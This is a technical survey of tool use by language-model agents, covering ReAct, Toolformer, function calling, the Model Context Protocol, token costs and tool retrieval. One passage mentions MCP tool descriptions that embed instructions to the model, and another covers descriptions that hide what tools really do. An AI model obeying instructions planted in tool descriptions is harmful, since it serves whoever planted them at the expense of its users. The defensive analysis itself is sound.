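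Context length no longer limits the number of tools so tightly, and describing a tool usually takes less text than giving a set of worked examples. A long list of tools still has drawbacks, mostly that it costs more and makes the model worse at choosing among them.

### A constant set-up for experiments

In ReAct, Yao and colleagues tested whether writing out thoughts improves a model's actions. In Toolformer, Schick and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to make useful tool calls. Both questions required changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. If the version with thoughts also had better tools, the tools could explain a higher score.

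Yao and colleagues apply this reasoning to their exemplars, calling the ALFWorld test a "fair and controlled comparison" because the prompts with and without thoughts came from the same solutions. They don't extend the argument to the tools, but both versions used the same ones. Toolformer with calls disabled has the same weights as the full version, so any difference between their scores comes from the calls.

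A fair comparison requires only that both versions have the same tools, so a researcher could give both a catalogue of 1,000 tools and the same way to search it. But failures to find a tool would then hide differences in how well the model uses it.

To take invented numbers, suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with thoughts and 40% without them when it has the right tool. If both versions find the right tool only half the time and fail otherwise, the scores fall to 30% and 20%, and a gap of 20 points becomes one of 10. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is roughly proportional to

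$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

This is 12 for the original rates and 37 for the lower ones, so the researcher would need about three times as many tasks. With 134 ALFWorld games, that would have been a problem.

In *API-Bank*, GPT-3.5's performance fell by 21% when it had to find the right tool as well as call it, and by a further 17% when it also had to plan a series of calls. A researcher could not tell from the final score alone which of these abilities the model lacked.

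Tool-use benchmarks are noisy even when the tools stay the same. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study in which repeated runs of one set-up produced scores up to 18.9 points apart. Researchers who want to isolate one ability therefore still have good reason to keep the tools constant, but that reason doesn't apply to somebody building an assistant for customers.

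### No shared format and no catalogue

An open tool set needs a supply of tools that a harness can run without special preparation and that have descriptions a model can read. Neither paper mentions the lack of such a supply, so this reason is an inference from what the researchers did. Yao and colleagues built their own Wikipedia interface, and Schick and colleagues connected five programs to their own call format. Neither system had a way for its model to use a tool written for the other.

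Many programs had documented interfaces in 2022, but the documentation was for programmers, who could read a manual and write the connecting code. There was no common format for presenting these programs to a model. Such a format would have been of limited use anyway, because the original GPT-3 was so bad at calling tools. This reason for fixing the tools therefore depends partly on models' need for demonstrations, since a shared format became worthwhile only once models could work from descriptions.

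The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now provides such a format. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, the largest effort to collect these servers found 64,611 of them. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, an average of almost nine per server, which is more than Toolformer had altogether.

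These numbers overstate what a model can use, because most published servers don't work when simply downloaded and started. The researchers who collected the 64,611 servers used a team of AI agents to repair them, and ended up with 37,288 (58%) that they could run and study. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, wrote two tools by hand and knew that both worked.

### Tools that the designers could check

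A designer who provides only a few tools can read each one's code, test it on awkward inputs and decide whether it could do harm. Since the model can affect the outside world only through its tools, checking all of them should set a limit on what it can do.

Yao and colleagues warn in ReAct's ethics statement that a model with access to the web or to physical environments might look up private information or take harmful actions. To reduce the risk, they limited their experiments to sites without private information and to actions without dangerous effects. The model could not edit Wikipedia, and its purchases in WebShop were not real. The risk explains which tools they allowed, but they don't give it as a reason for allowing only a few.

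Schick and colleagues make no similar argument in the main text of their paper, but Toolformer's tools were at least as safe. All five only return text, so the worst a call to the calendar or the translator can do is put something false into the answer.

How far does this protection depend on the list being short? Let $h(t, x)$ be the harm that tool $t$ does when the model calls it with input $x$, and let $X_t$ be all the inputs it accepts. The worst that a single call can do with a tool set $T$ is

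$$H(T) = \max_{t \in T}\; \max_{x \in X_t}\; h(t, x).$$

Adding a tool can raise $H(T)$ but never lower it, which is the argument for a short list. But $H(T)$ depends on the most dangerous tool, not the number of tools. A hundred tools that each look up one kind of public record may do less harm than one shell, a program that passes typed commands to the computer's operating system. A model with a shell can delete files, install software or send data to another computer, all through the same tool, and no designer can test every command in advance.

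A browser raises the same problem. WebShop's `click` command would spend money in a real shop with a stored credit card, so the task was safe because the shop was simulated rather than because the model had only two commands.

Combinations of calls can also do harm that no single call would. One tool might read a customer's file and another send an email. Each may be fine alone, but together they can send the file to the wrong person. The number of pairs grows quickly:

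$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which is 10 for 5 tools, 1,225 for 50 and 499,500 for 1,000. A designer could think through 10 pairs in an afternoon. Toolformer's limit of one call per input avoided the issue altogether.

A short list of narrow tools gives real protection and makes testing practical, but adding a shell or an unrestricted browser removes most of that protection.

### Descriptions that don't match the tools

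When the designer writes the tools, the descriptions are usually accurate and mistakes are easy to fix. A model choosing from an open catalogue depends on descriptions written by strangers, because it sees each tool's name, inputs and description but not its code.

Shi and colleagues measured how often the two disagree. They compare what a description claims with what the code does, distinguishing the tool's functions $F$ from its effects on the surrounding system $E$. A tool is inconsistent if

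$$F_{\text{claimed}} \neq F_{\text{actual}} \quad \text{or} \quad E_{\text{actual}} \not\subseteq E_{\text{claimed}}.$$

A tool's functions must match its description exactly, with nothing extra or missing, but its effects count against it only if they are undisclosed. One example given is a tool that reports the weather but also stores the user's city, updates a profile and sends a record of the query to an analytics service. The developer may mean no harm, but neither the model nor the user can learn about these effects from the description.

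To check thousands of tools, Shi and colleagues had a language model compare each description with the relevant code. They asked the model both whether the two were consistent and whether they were inconsistent, because the wording tends to influence the answer. If the answers conflicted, they called the model again to decide.

They found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all, possibly because some developers didn't realise that the software took descriptions from comments in their code. About three quarters of the inconsistent tools had descriptions that didn't match their function, and the rest had undisclosed effects. The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. One tool described as a weather forecast looked up exchange rates.

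The actual rate may be somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that their method had marked as inconsistent and 200 that it had marked as consistent, and found 8 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. Applying these error rates to all 17,030 tools with usable descriptions gives about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13%. This correction is rough because it relies on so few errors. The study also covers only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working servers.

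Most such mismatches don't require an attacker. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature that never gets finished. These mismatches can still cause a call to fail, lead the model to choose a worse tool, or result in an unwanted change to the user's files.

Some tool descriptions seem designed to influence the model. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports six suspicious descriptions in one open registry that contain instructions to the model as well as information about the tool. Six is a small number, and a developer might include such an instruction for an innocent reason. The study also confirmed security flaws in 37 servers, so even an accurate description doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe.

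Existing security scanners do little to catch inaccurate descriptions. Of 197 confirmed cases, a scanner for MCP tools flagged 50, and one for ordinary Python code flagged 34. Shi and colleagues' method found 192, but the comparison favors it because the cases came from a sample of its own results.

A fixed list doesn't remove this problem if the tools run on someone else's computer. The owner can change the code behind a tool without changing its name or description, just as Schick and colleagues replaced one version of Atlas with another. The tool's behavior then no longer matches what the designer checked, even though the list in the prompt is the same.

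### What replaces a short list

People can no longer check every tool in a large catalogue, so developers rely on several partial safeguards. One is to accept tools only from trusted sources. Jawad and Brunel note that open catalogues often require little more than a free account to publish a tool, whereas companies can vet the tools in their own catalogues. In Shi and colleagues' data, 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, which suggests that choosing by source could work well. The researchers recommend that registries compare descriptions with code before they accept a server, and that users run such checks before they connect one.

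Permissions limit what a tool can do, regardless of its description. The operating system might let a file tool read one folder and nothing else, or a weather tool contact only the weather service. The second restriction would stop the tool in Shi and colleagues' example from reporting queries to an outside analytics service, even if nobody knew about the reporting. For a shell, permissions matter more than the length of the tool list, because they determine which files and networks its commands can reach.

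Many harnesses also ask the user to approve certain calls, such as making a payment or deleting a file. This works best when the user can tell from the request what will happen. If a tool has undisclosed effects, the user sees the same incomplete description as the model and may approve the call for the same reason the model proposed it. Frequent requests take time, and people may stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve approval for calls that are hard to undo and use permissions to control the rest.

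None of these safeguards gives the certainty that Yao and colleagues had with two read-only Wikipedia tools. But those tools could not book a flight or change a file, and a system that has to do such things can't rely on harmless tools alone for safety.

### Which reasons still hold

Models largely no longer need demonstrations to use tools, and developers now largely have a shared format and a catalogue for them. Context is no longer limited to 2,048 tokens, although a long tool list still takes up space in the prompt. Experiments still benefit from a constant tool set, and a short list is still easier to check if its tools are narrow. Developers also have a newer reason to keep the list stable during a task, because providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of the prompt stays the same.

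## Tool definitions supplied at run time, and what long lists cost

Adding a unit converter to ReAct required a new example in the prompt for each benchmark, and adding one to Toolformer required another round of training. Later systems let a developer send the model a short description of the converter along with the user's question, so the tool set could change with each request. But the model still had to process every description, so the length of the list became the new constraint.

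### Descriptions in place of exemplars

Among LangChain's early agents, the one for searching documents accepted only the two tools in its ready-made Wikipedia prompt, but the zero-shot ReAct agent accepted any tools. The developer gave each tool a name and a short description, and the software wrote them into a template, one tool per line. The template then gave instructions to alternate between a thought, an action, the action's input and an observation, and to choose each action from the names in the list. The agent was called "zero-shot" because the template contained no examples.

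The design had two weak points. Each tool took a single piece of text as input, and the model had to decide what to write from the tool's description alone. A converter might need "7000 ft to m" but get "7,000 feet in meters". The harness also found each call by matching the model's text against a pattern, so a missing label or an extra remark could make the call fail, as happened with GPT-4o in the tests by Bhambri and colleagues.

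In *Gorilla* (2023), Patil, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to write calls to machine-learning programs in three public collections. In one version of the training, each question came with the documentation of a relevant program, and the model learned to copy details from it instead of recalling them. Unlike Toolformer, which had learned five particular tools, this model could follow new documentation without more training if the maintainers later moved a program or replaced one of its components. It saw only one program's documentation at a time, chosen by search software.

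### Function calling and typed definitions

In June 2023, OpenAI built this skill into its commercial models. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that accept a list of functions with each request. OpenAI had fine-tuned them to detect when a question requires a function and to reply with a call in JSON. Developers describe each function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields a piece of JSON must have and their types.

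Here is an invented definition for the unit converter:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_length",
  "description": "Convert a length from one unit to another.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "value": {"type": "number"},
      "from": {"type": "string", "enum": ["ft", "m", "mi", "km"]},
      "to": {"type": "string", "enum": ["ft", "m", "mi", "km"]}
    },
    "required": ["value", "from", "to"]
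  }
}
```

If a user asks how high 7,000 feet is in meters, the model should produce this call:

```json
{"name": "convert_length", "arguments": {"value": 7000, "from": "ft", "to": "m"}}
```

The harness reads the name, passes the three arguments to the converter and puts the result, 2133.6, into the context. The schema removes guesswork about the input by requiring a number and two units from a list of four. Companies' formats differ slightly (OpenAI uses "parameters" where this example uses "inputSchema") but carry the same information. Without spaces and line breaks, the definition has about 300 characters, or roughly 75 tokens at four characters per token. An exemplar in ReAct's HotpotQA prompt took about 240 tokens.

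Fine-tuning makes a well-formed call likely but doesn't guarantee it. Current services therefore offer a strict mode, which appears in OpenAI's examples and among the options in Anthropic's *Tool reference* documentation. In strict mode, software rules out any token that would break the schema, much as Schick and colleagues had blocked tokens to switch off Toolformer's calls. This ensures that the converter gets a valid unit, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

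In *OpenAI*, a blog post written on the day of the launch, Willison called function calling "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". He was right about the loop of calls and results, but the split between context and weights was new. Toolformer's training stored both knowledge of the tools and the tendency to call them in the weights. Function calling keeps that tendency in the weights but puts the tool definitions in the context, so a developer can change the tools from one request to the next.

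Developers can still use exemplars. Anthropic lets them attach example inputs to a tool definition, which helps when the schema alone doesn't show how to structure a complicated input. These examples show only one tool's input, so developers don't have to write out a whole task with thoughts and observations.

A model can evidently manage without good tool names, but only if the descriptions are good. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced the names of functions and arguments with meaningless labels such as "func_1". Performance dropped by only about 3% in a collection with a detailed description for each of its 1,200 functions, but it fell to nearly zero in two others, whose tools were more generic and harder to tell apart by their descriptions.

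### The Model Context Protocol

With function calling, each developer had to write the tool definitions and the connecting code. If 10 applications each use 50 services and every connection is custom, developers have to build 500 connections. With a shared format, each application and each service only has to support that format once, which takes 60 implementations.

Anthropic introduced MCP as such a format in November 2024. The owner of a service writes an MCP server, and the harness contains a client that communicates with it:

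1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description and an input schema like the converter's.
3. The harness puts the definitions into the model's context along with the user's question.
4. The model writes a call.
5. The client sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool, and the harness adds the result to the context.

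The model takes part only in step 4, and to the model, a tool from an MCP server is no different from one the developer wrote. The server also returns error messages. In an example from *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, a flight search rejects a departure date in the past and gives the current date. The harness should pass such messages to the model so that it can correct the call.

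The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2024 already allowed a server's tool list to change. The server can notify the client, which then requests the new list. In an example for the protocol's Python library, when the model calls a tool named `enable_reports`, the server adds a second tool, `sprint_report`, and notifies every client that has asked for these notifications.

But the notification goes to the client, and the new tool reaches the model only if the harness updates the context. Not all harnesses do this. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum for the code editor Cursor, users report that the editor ignored these notifications during a session. One user describes servers that start with only a login tool and add the user's own tools after login. If the client ignores the change, $T$ grows but $K$ does not, in the notation of the four conditions, and the user has to restart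 the session after logging in.

The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Earlier versions had sessions, in which a server could remember what a client had done before. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed them, mainly so that any copy of a server can answer any request. As a result, the list of tools may change over time, and it may depend on what the user has permission to do, but it must no longer differ from one connection to another or change as a side effect of other requests. A shop could still offer a refund tool only to customers who have logged in, because their requests carry proof of permission. It could not reveal the tool to one client just because that client had called some other tool first. (The `enable_reports` example seems to fit this rule only because the new tool appears for everyone.)

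According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers should also always return their tools in the same order, and must state how long a client may reuse the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Both changes reduce the resources needed to send the same list repeatedly.

Anthropic no longer owns the Model Context Protocol. In December 2025, the project announced that Anthropic was donating the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up as a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. In November 2026, the maintainers announced on the project's blog that they would publish two versions a year, with the next due on 30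 March 2027.

### Which of the four conditions changed

Run-time definitions mainly relax condition 1, that the designer chooses the tools before the task. OpenAI didn't need to know about the converter when it trained its models, and a developer who writes a general assistant doesn't need to know which servers its users will connect. Somebody still has to choose the tools, but the user can do it just before asking the question.

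Condition 4, that the designer knows the tools suit the task, no longer holds either. When a user connects servers for email, calendars and code, the model receives all the servers' tools with every question, including questions that need none of them.

Condition 2 still holds, since the model sees every definition, and it has become easier to meet. In ReAct, somebody had to keep the exemplars consistent with the tools the harness could run. Now the harness builds the context from the same list it uses to run the calls, so $K = T$ without extra work.

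Condition 3 usually holds too. MCP allows the list to change during a task, but many applications fetch it once at the start.

### Paying for the list at every step

The harness has to send the complete list with every request. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* (current in November 2026) gives the example of five servers, for GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the model has done anything. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites what is probably the same set-up, with 58 tools, and mentions others that exceed 134,000 tokens.

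That is about 950 tokens per tool, far more than the 75 for the converter, because real tools often have many arguments and long explanations. Other collections have shorter definitions. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with simulated software, defines over 300 tools in about 30,000 tokens, or about 100 tokens per tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) use a rough figure of 200 tokens per tool.

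Suppose that a catalogue has $N$ tools with an average of $d$ tokens each, and that a task takes $S$ steps, each with its own request. The list then adds

$$C = N \, d \, S$$

input tokens to the task. For 200 tools of 200 tokens and 20 steps, this is 200 × 200 × 20 = 800,000 tokens. They come on top of the question, the results and everything the model writes.

Caching makes this much cheaper, because the provider charges less for the beginning of a prompt if the previous request started with exactly the same tokens. If the price of a cached token is a fraction $r$ of the full price, the list costs as much as

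$$C_{\text{cached}} = N \, d \, \big(1 + (S - 1)\, r\big)$$

full-price tokens. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agents on one software task, assumes a discount of 90%, so that $r = 0.1$. The 20 steps then cost the same as 40,000 × 2.9 = 116,000 tokens. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens, the list would cost $2.40 without caching and about $0.35 with it. (Some providers charge extra for storing the prompt, which this leaves out.)

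The result depends heavily on how long the definitions are.

| Tokens per tool | List of 200 tools | 20 steps without caching | 20 steps with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 58,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 800,000 | 116,000 |
| 950 | 190,000 | 3,800,000 | 551,000 |

At 950 tokens per tool, the list would not fit into the 128,000-token context of GPT-4 Turbo. Caching doesn't help, because cached tokens take up as much of the context as uncached ones.

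The discount also applies only while the list stays the same. Definitions normally come near the start of the prompt, so if a tool is added at step 11, the provider charges full price to process the whole list again, along with the conversation so far. In the example with 200 tokens per tool, this raises the cost of the list from the equivalent of 116,000 full-price tokens to 152,000. Reordering the tools has the same effect. If a server returned them in a different order at every step, the cost would go back to 800,000, which is why MCP now calls for a fixed order.

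Caching saves a smaller share of the cost of a whole task than of the list, because the model's output and any new results get no discount. In the comparison of agents, caching reduced the cost of a run with GPT-5.6 Terra from about 10.5 cents to 3.1 cents, a factor of 3.4. The number of steps can affect the cost more than caching does. One model in the same study got stuck and made 108 tool calls, each with a charge for the list, and its run cost about ten times as much as a typical one.

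### Accuracy with more tools

Anthropic's documentation also states that Claude becomes worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. The page gives no data for this, and the controlled studies show that the threshold depends on the model and on the other tools in the list.

In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests. They took questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with one function that the model should call, and added randomly chosen functions from the rest of the benchmark until the list reached a set length, from 8,192 tokens (49 tools on average) to 120,000 (741 tools). They also varied the position of the right function in the list. The questions stayed the same, so a lower score can only come from the longer list or the function's position.

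*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models, released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model answered 31 questions twice, once with only the functions it needed and once with 128 functions. The extra functions came from unrelated subjects.

Repantis and colleagues studied much shorter lists. Their software ranked all the tools in a catalogue by how well they matched the question, then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the top five every time or a list whose length a small trained program chose for each question.

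| Study | Model | Tools in the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate and colleagues | GPT-4o | 49 to 741 | 94% correct at best, 76% at worst |
| | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 49 to 741 | 93% at best, 22% at worst |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49 to 741 | 86% at best, 9% at worst |
| Patel and colleagues | 14 models | Only those needed, or 128 | 2.3 points lower on average with 128 |
| Repantis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Varying short list, or always 5 | 93.1% with the varying list, 87.1% with 5 |

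The first two studies tested tool lists of different lengths, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both draw on the same benchmark, where a definition averages about 165 tokens, so 128 functions take up some 21,000 tokens. Kate and colleagues report clear losses only from 65,536 tokens, or 417 tools. They also tested older models, among which GPT-4o's performance fell far less than the others'.

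The small loss in the second study is uncertain, because 2.3 points across 14 models and 31 questions is about 10 answers out of 434. Patel and colleagues warn against reading much into the result for any single model, but the small average loss suggests that over 100 irrelevant tools are not a serious problem for recent models.

Comparisons between different tasks tend to exaggerate the effect of long tool lists, because tasks that need more tools are usually harder in other ways. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which treats the number of tools as a measure of complexity, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in those with seven, which is still a short list. Its score fell more, from 82.3 to 51.2, as the number of turns rose from one to seven.

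*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, with and without extra MCP tools. Accuracy was lower on tasks for which more tools existed, even when the agents didn't have those tools, so at least part of the decline came from the tasks themselves.

Shortening the list only partly solves the problem. *Live API-Bench* kept the same questions but removed tools that the questions didn't require. The agents chose the right function more often, but even with 90% of the tools removed, the best ReAct agent based on GPT-4o completed only 71% of the tasks.

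### Similar tools and long contexts

A longer list of tools can lower accuracy because the model may confuse the right tool with others on the list, and because a longer context can itself lower accuracy, whatever the extra text is about. The studies allow these two effects to be examined separately.

Repantis and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of confusion. Five definitions take only about 1,000 tokens, so context length can't explain why Claude did worse with them. But the ranking selected these five because they resembled the question, so they often resembled each other too. One of the study's catalogues contains the functions `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`.

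Some of the gain from shorter lists is almost automatic, because if the right tool ranks first and the list has only one entry, the model has no other tool to choose. When the right tool ranks second to fifth, the list has to include at least one wrong tool above it. Shorter lists made an even larger difference on those questions, with 76.8% correct compared with 60.9%. A benchmark that accepts only one of two near-identical functions may also be stricter than a user, since it counts the other as an error even when either would do the job.

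Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their system, which builds its own library of scientific functions. A library of 500 functions sometimes led to lower accuracy than one of 100. They attribute this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. The system shows the model only a few functions at a time, and some errors arose because it had selected a near-duplicate to show instead of the right function.

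Open catalogues make such duplicates more likely, because the people who write the tools don't coordinate. Two MCP servers may each have a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for example by prefixing each tool's name with an identifier for the server. The server's own name is not reliable enough, because two servers may share it. Distinct names prevent the harness from running the wrong tool, but the model still has to choose the right one.

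Kate and colleagues also tested the effect of length alone, without any choice of tools. They gave models the output of a single tool, such as a list of rental cars, and asked for one detail or a simple calculation. As the output grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, and the larger Llama model's fell from 74% to 35%. A long context can therefore reduce accuracy considerably even when it contains no similar tools. The two models compared in roughly the same way in the test with many tools, where Llama got at most 32% right among 741 functions, regardless of the correct function's position in the list.

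How much a long context lowers accuracy depends on what the model has to find. In another test, a tool call required a detail the user had mentioned at the start of a long conversation, such as the location of an office. The larger Llama model got 96% of these calls right after 10,000 tokens and 99% after 80,000. When the same kind of information came from an earlier tool's JSON output, its accuracy fell from 38% to 19% over the same range. Tool definitions are also JSON, which may be one reason why long lists of them were so hard for this model.

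Thirty to 50 tools is therefore a reasonable warning threshold but not a general rule. Recent models performed well with 128 tools when the extra ones were irrelevant, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made mistakes with five similar ones. Shortening the list always saves tokens, but it reduces confusion only if it removes similar tools, and software that ranks tools by how well they match the request tends to keep those.

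## Finding tools during a task

Most requests need only a few of the tools in a large catalogue, so a harness can keep the other tools' definitions out of the context. In tool retrieval, software picks a few tools that match the user's request before the model starts work. In tool search, the model calls a search tool to find the tools it needs as it works. Retrieval is simpler and usually faster, but the software has to predict every tool a task will need from the opening request.

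### Choosing tools before the model starts

Retrieval software has to measure how well each tool matches a request. The usual method relies on an embedding model, a small neural network that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores a vector for each tool's documentation $d_i$. When a request $q$ arrives, it ranks the tools by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

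$$\text{sim}(q, d_i) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(d_i)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(d_i) \rVert},$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. The top $k$ tools go into the context. An older method, BM25, compares the words themselves and gives more weight to rare ones.

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, applied retrieval to 16,464 APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another. They collected 53,190 APIs from the online marketplace RapidAPI and kept those that worked reliably. To train a retriever, they had ChatGPT read the documentation of a few APIs at a time and write requests that would need them. They used nearly 200,000 of these requests, each with a list of relevant APIs, to train an embedding model to give each request a vector close to those of its APIs.

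The trained retriever scored 84.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives more credit for relevant APIs near the top of the first five, compared with 45.4 for OpenAI's general embedding model and 17.0 for BM25. Qin and colleagues then gave the top five APIs to ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to use tools. It completed 67.3% of the test requests, slightly more than the 66.7% it completed when given the APIs that ChatGPT had written the requests for. Qin and colleagues explain that the retriever sometimes found a better API for the same job.

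This test suited the retriever, because ChatGPT had written the test requests in the same way as the training requests. The retriever did much worse on the machine-learning programs that Patil and colleagues had collected for Gorilla. For questions about Hugging Face, one of the three collections, ToolLLaMA wrote the right call 88.8% of the time when given the correct documentation, but 16.8% of the time when the retriever chose the documentation. On the other two collections, its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 51.2% and from 88.6% to 40.6%.

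*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) used retrieval to choose among MCP servers. The system ranks the servers by how well they match the task, can test the best candidates with a sample query, and shows the model only the top one. On a set of web-search tasks, the model chose the right server in 43.13% of trials, compared with 18.20% after a simple keyword filter and 13.62% when it saw every server's description. The average prompt shrank from 2,134 tokens to 1,084.

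The low score when the model was given every description is surprising, because 2,134 tokens would hold only about a dozen definitions of ordinary length, and other models choose well from much longer lists. Perhaps several servers could search the web and only one counted as correct. In a separate stress test, the success rate was above 90% with fewer than about 30 candidate servers, but most trials failed with more than about 100. Gan and Sun conclude that retrieval becomes less precise as a catalogue grows.

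Retrieval can work well in a small catalogue. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a hit rate of 97.1% when retrieving three tools per request from 121 tools on five servers. Retrieval used 99.6% fewer tokens than showing the model every tool.

### Why one query misses tools

A request usually states a goal but not the steps. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) gives the example "Debug the file", which requires tools to read files, analyse code and run commands. Only the file-reading tool is close to the wording of the request. The model may be unable to choose a command until it has read the file.

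Tools for one step can dominate the search results even when the request names every step. *Dynamic ReAct* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) reports a tool search based on a request to monitor Twitter mentions and messages and add a to-do list of replies to Google Sheets. The results printed in the paper are all Twitter tools, including one for usage statistics, and none can write to a spreadsheet.

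Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. If $R$ is the set of tools that a request needs and $L_k$ the first $k$ tools in the ranking, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap L_k|}{|R|},$$

and the list is complete if it contains all of $R$. Zhang used 7,961 requests from ToolRet, a tool-retrieval benchmark, and a standard embedding model with $k = 10$. The list was complete for 67% of the requests that needed one tool, 43% of those that needed two, 17% with three and 13% with four or more. The overall figure of 51% hides this decline because more than half the requests need only one tool.

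These figures are roughly what we would expect if the retriever found each tool independently. The embedding-based methods had an average recall of between 53% and 61% on requests that needed several tools. If each of four needed tools has a 60% chance of being in the list, the chance that all four are there is $0.6^4 = 0.13$.

An agent usually fails a task when its list lacks a tool it needs. Zhang gave an agent the 16 top-ranked tools for each of 60 tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which the list included every tool it needed, and only 2 of the other 39. With exactly the right tools, it completed 26 of those 39, so the missing tools explain most of the failures.

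*ToolReAGt*, by Braunschweiler, Doddipatla and Zorila, proposes one remedy, which is to split the request into smaller tasks first and then retrieve tools for each. This should help with the spreadsheet example, but it helps less when the need for a tool depends on an earlier result, such as an error message the model has not yet seen.

### Letting the model search

In Fei and colleagues' system, MCP-Zero, the model asks for a tool whenever it finds that it needs one. It writes a short request with two fields, one for the kind of server and one for the operation. The software first finds servers that match the first field, then ranks their tools by

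$$\text{score} = (s_{\text{server}} \times s_{\text{tool}}) \times \max(s_{\text{server}}, s_{\text{tool}}),$$

where the two values of $s$ are similarities between the request and the descriptions. The last factor favors a strong match on one field. With invented values of 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.32, while two moderate matches of 0.63 give only 0.25, although the products of the two similarities are almost the same. The model can then call the tool it receives, or reword its request and try again.

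The catalogue for MCP-Zero has 2,797 tools from 308 servers, with definitions totalling 248,100 tokens. Fei and colleagues also tested the method on 48 tools from API-Bank. The table gives the percentage of correct tool choices in multi-turn conversations. "Few tools" means a selection from the relevant subject, about three tools on average judging by the token counts.

| Model | Few tools, all shown | Few tools, MCP-Zero | 48 tools, all shown | 48 tools, MCP-Zero |
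|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 91.4 | 60.2 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.6 |

With 48 tools, searching reduced the average number of tokens from 6,402 to 159, but it made a large difference to accuracy only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With few tools, it made two of the three models less accurate. Retrieval with the user's own words found the right tool only 65% of the time. Requests written by the model work better, partly because they describe operations, as tool documentation does, while users tend to describe goals.

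Gaurav and colleagues compared five designs for an agent that follows ReAct's loop and preferred one with two permanent tools, `search_tools` and `load_tools`. The model can send several queries at once. For each query, the software finds 20 candidates, then removes duplicates and keeps at most five tools per application. The model then chooses which of these tools to load, usually fewer than five. For the Twitter request, the model wrote one query about mentions and messages and another about spreadsheets, and loaded two tools from each application.

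Gaurav and colleagues report that their approach loads up to 50% fewer tools without losing task accuracy. But they used a private catalogue of unstated size, and their only detailed accuracy figures are for retrieval. They also had to add a reminder to the search results, because the model tried to call tools it had found but not loaded.

DeepAgent, which Li and colleagues built on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives clearer evidence about when to search for tools. The model can stop its reasoning at any point to write a search query. The harness returns the best-matching tools, and a second model summarises their documentation if it is long. Li and colleagues compared this with giving the same agent tools retrieved beforehand. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agent received the right tools at the start.

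| Benchmark | Tools in catalogue | Retrieved beforehand | Searched during the task | Right tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | About 16,000 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| ToolHop | About 3,900 | 37.0 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| TMDB (films) | 54 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 89.0 |
| Spotify (music) | 40 | 43.9 | 50.9 | 75.4 |

Searching during the task raised the average from 42.0% to 52.6%. The gain was largest with 54 tools and smallest with about 3,900, so Li and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the gains are largest for large catalogues. The gap to the last column was also largest on the two small benchmarks, so a small catalogue doesn't guarantee that the model will find the right tools.

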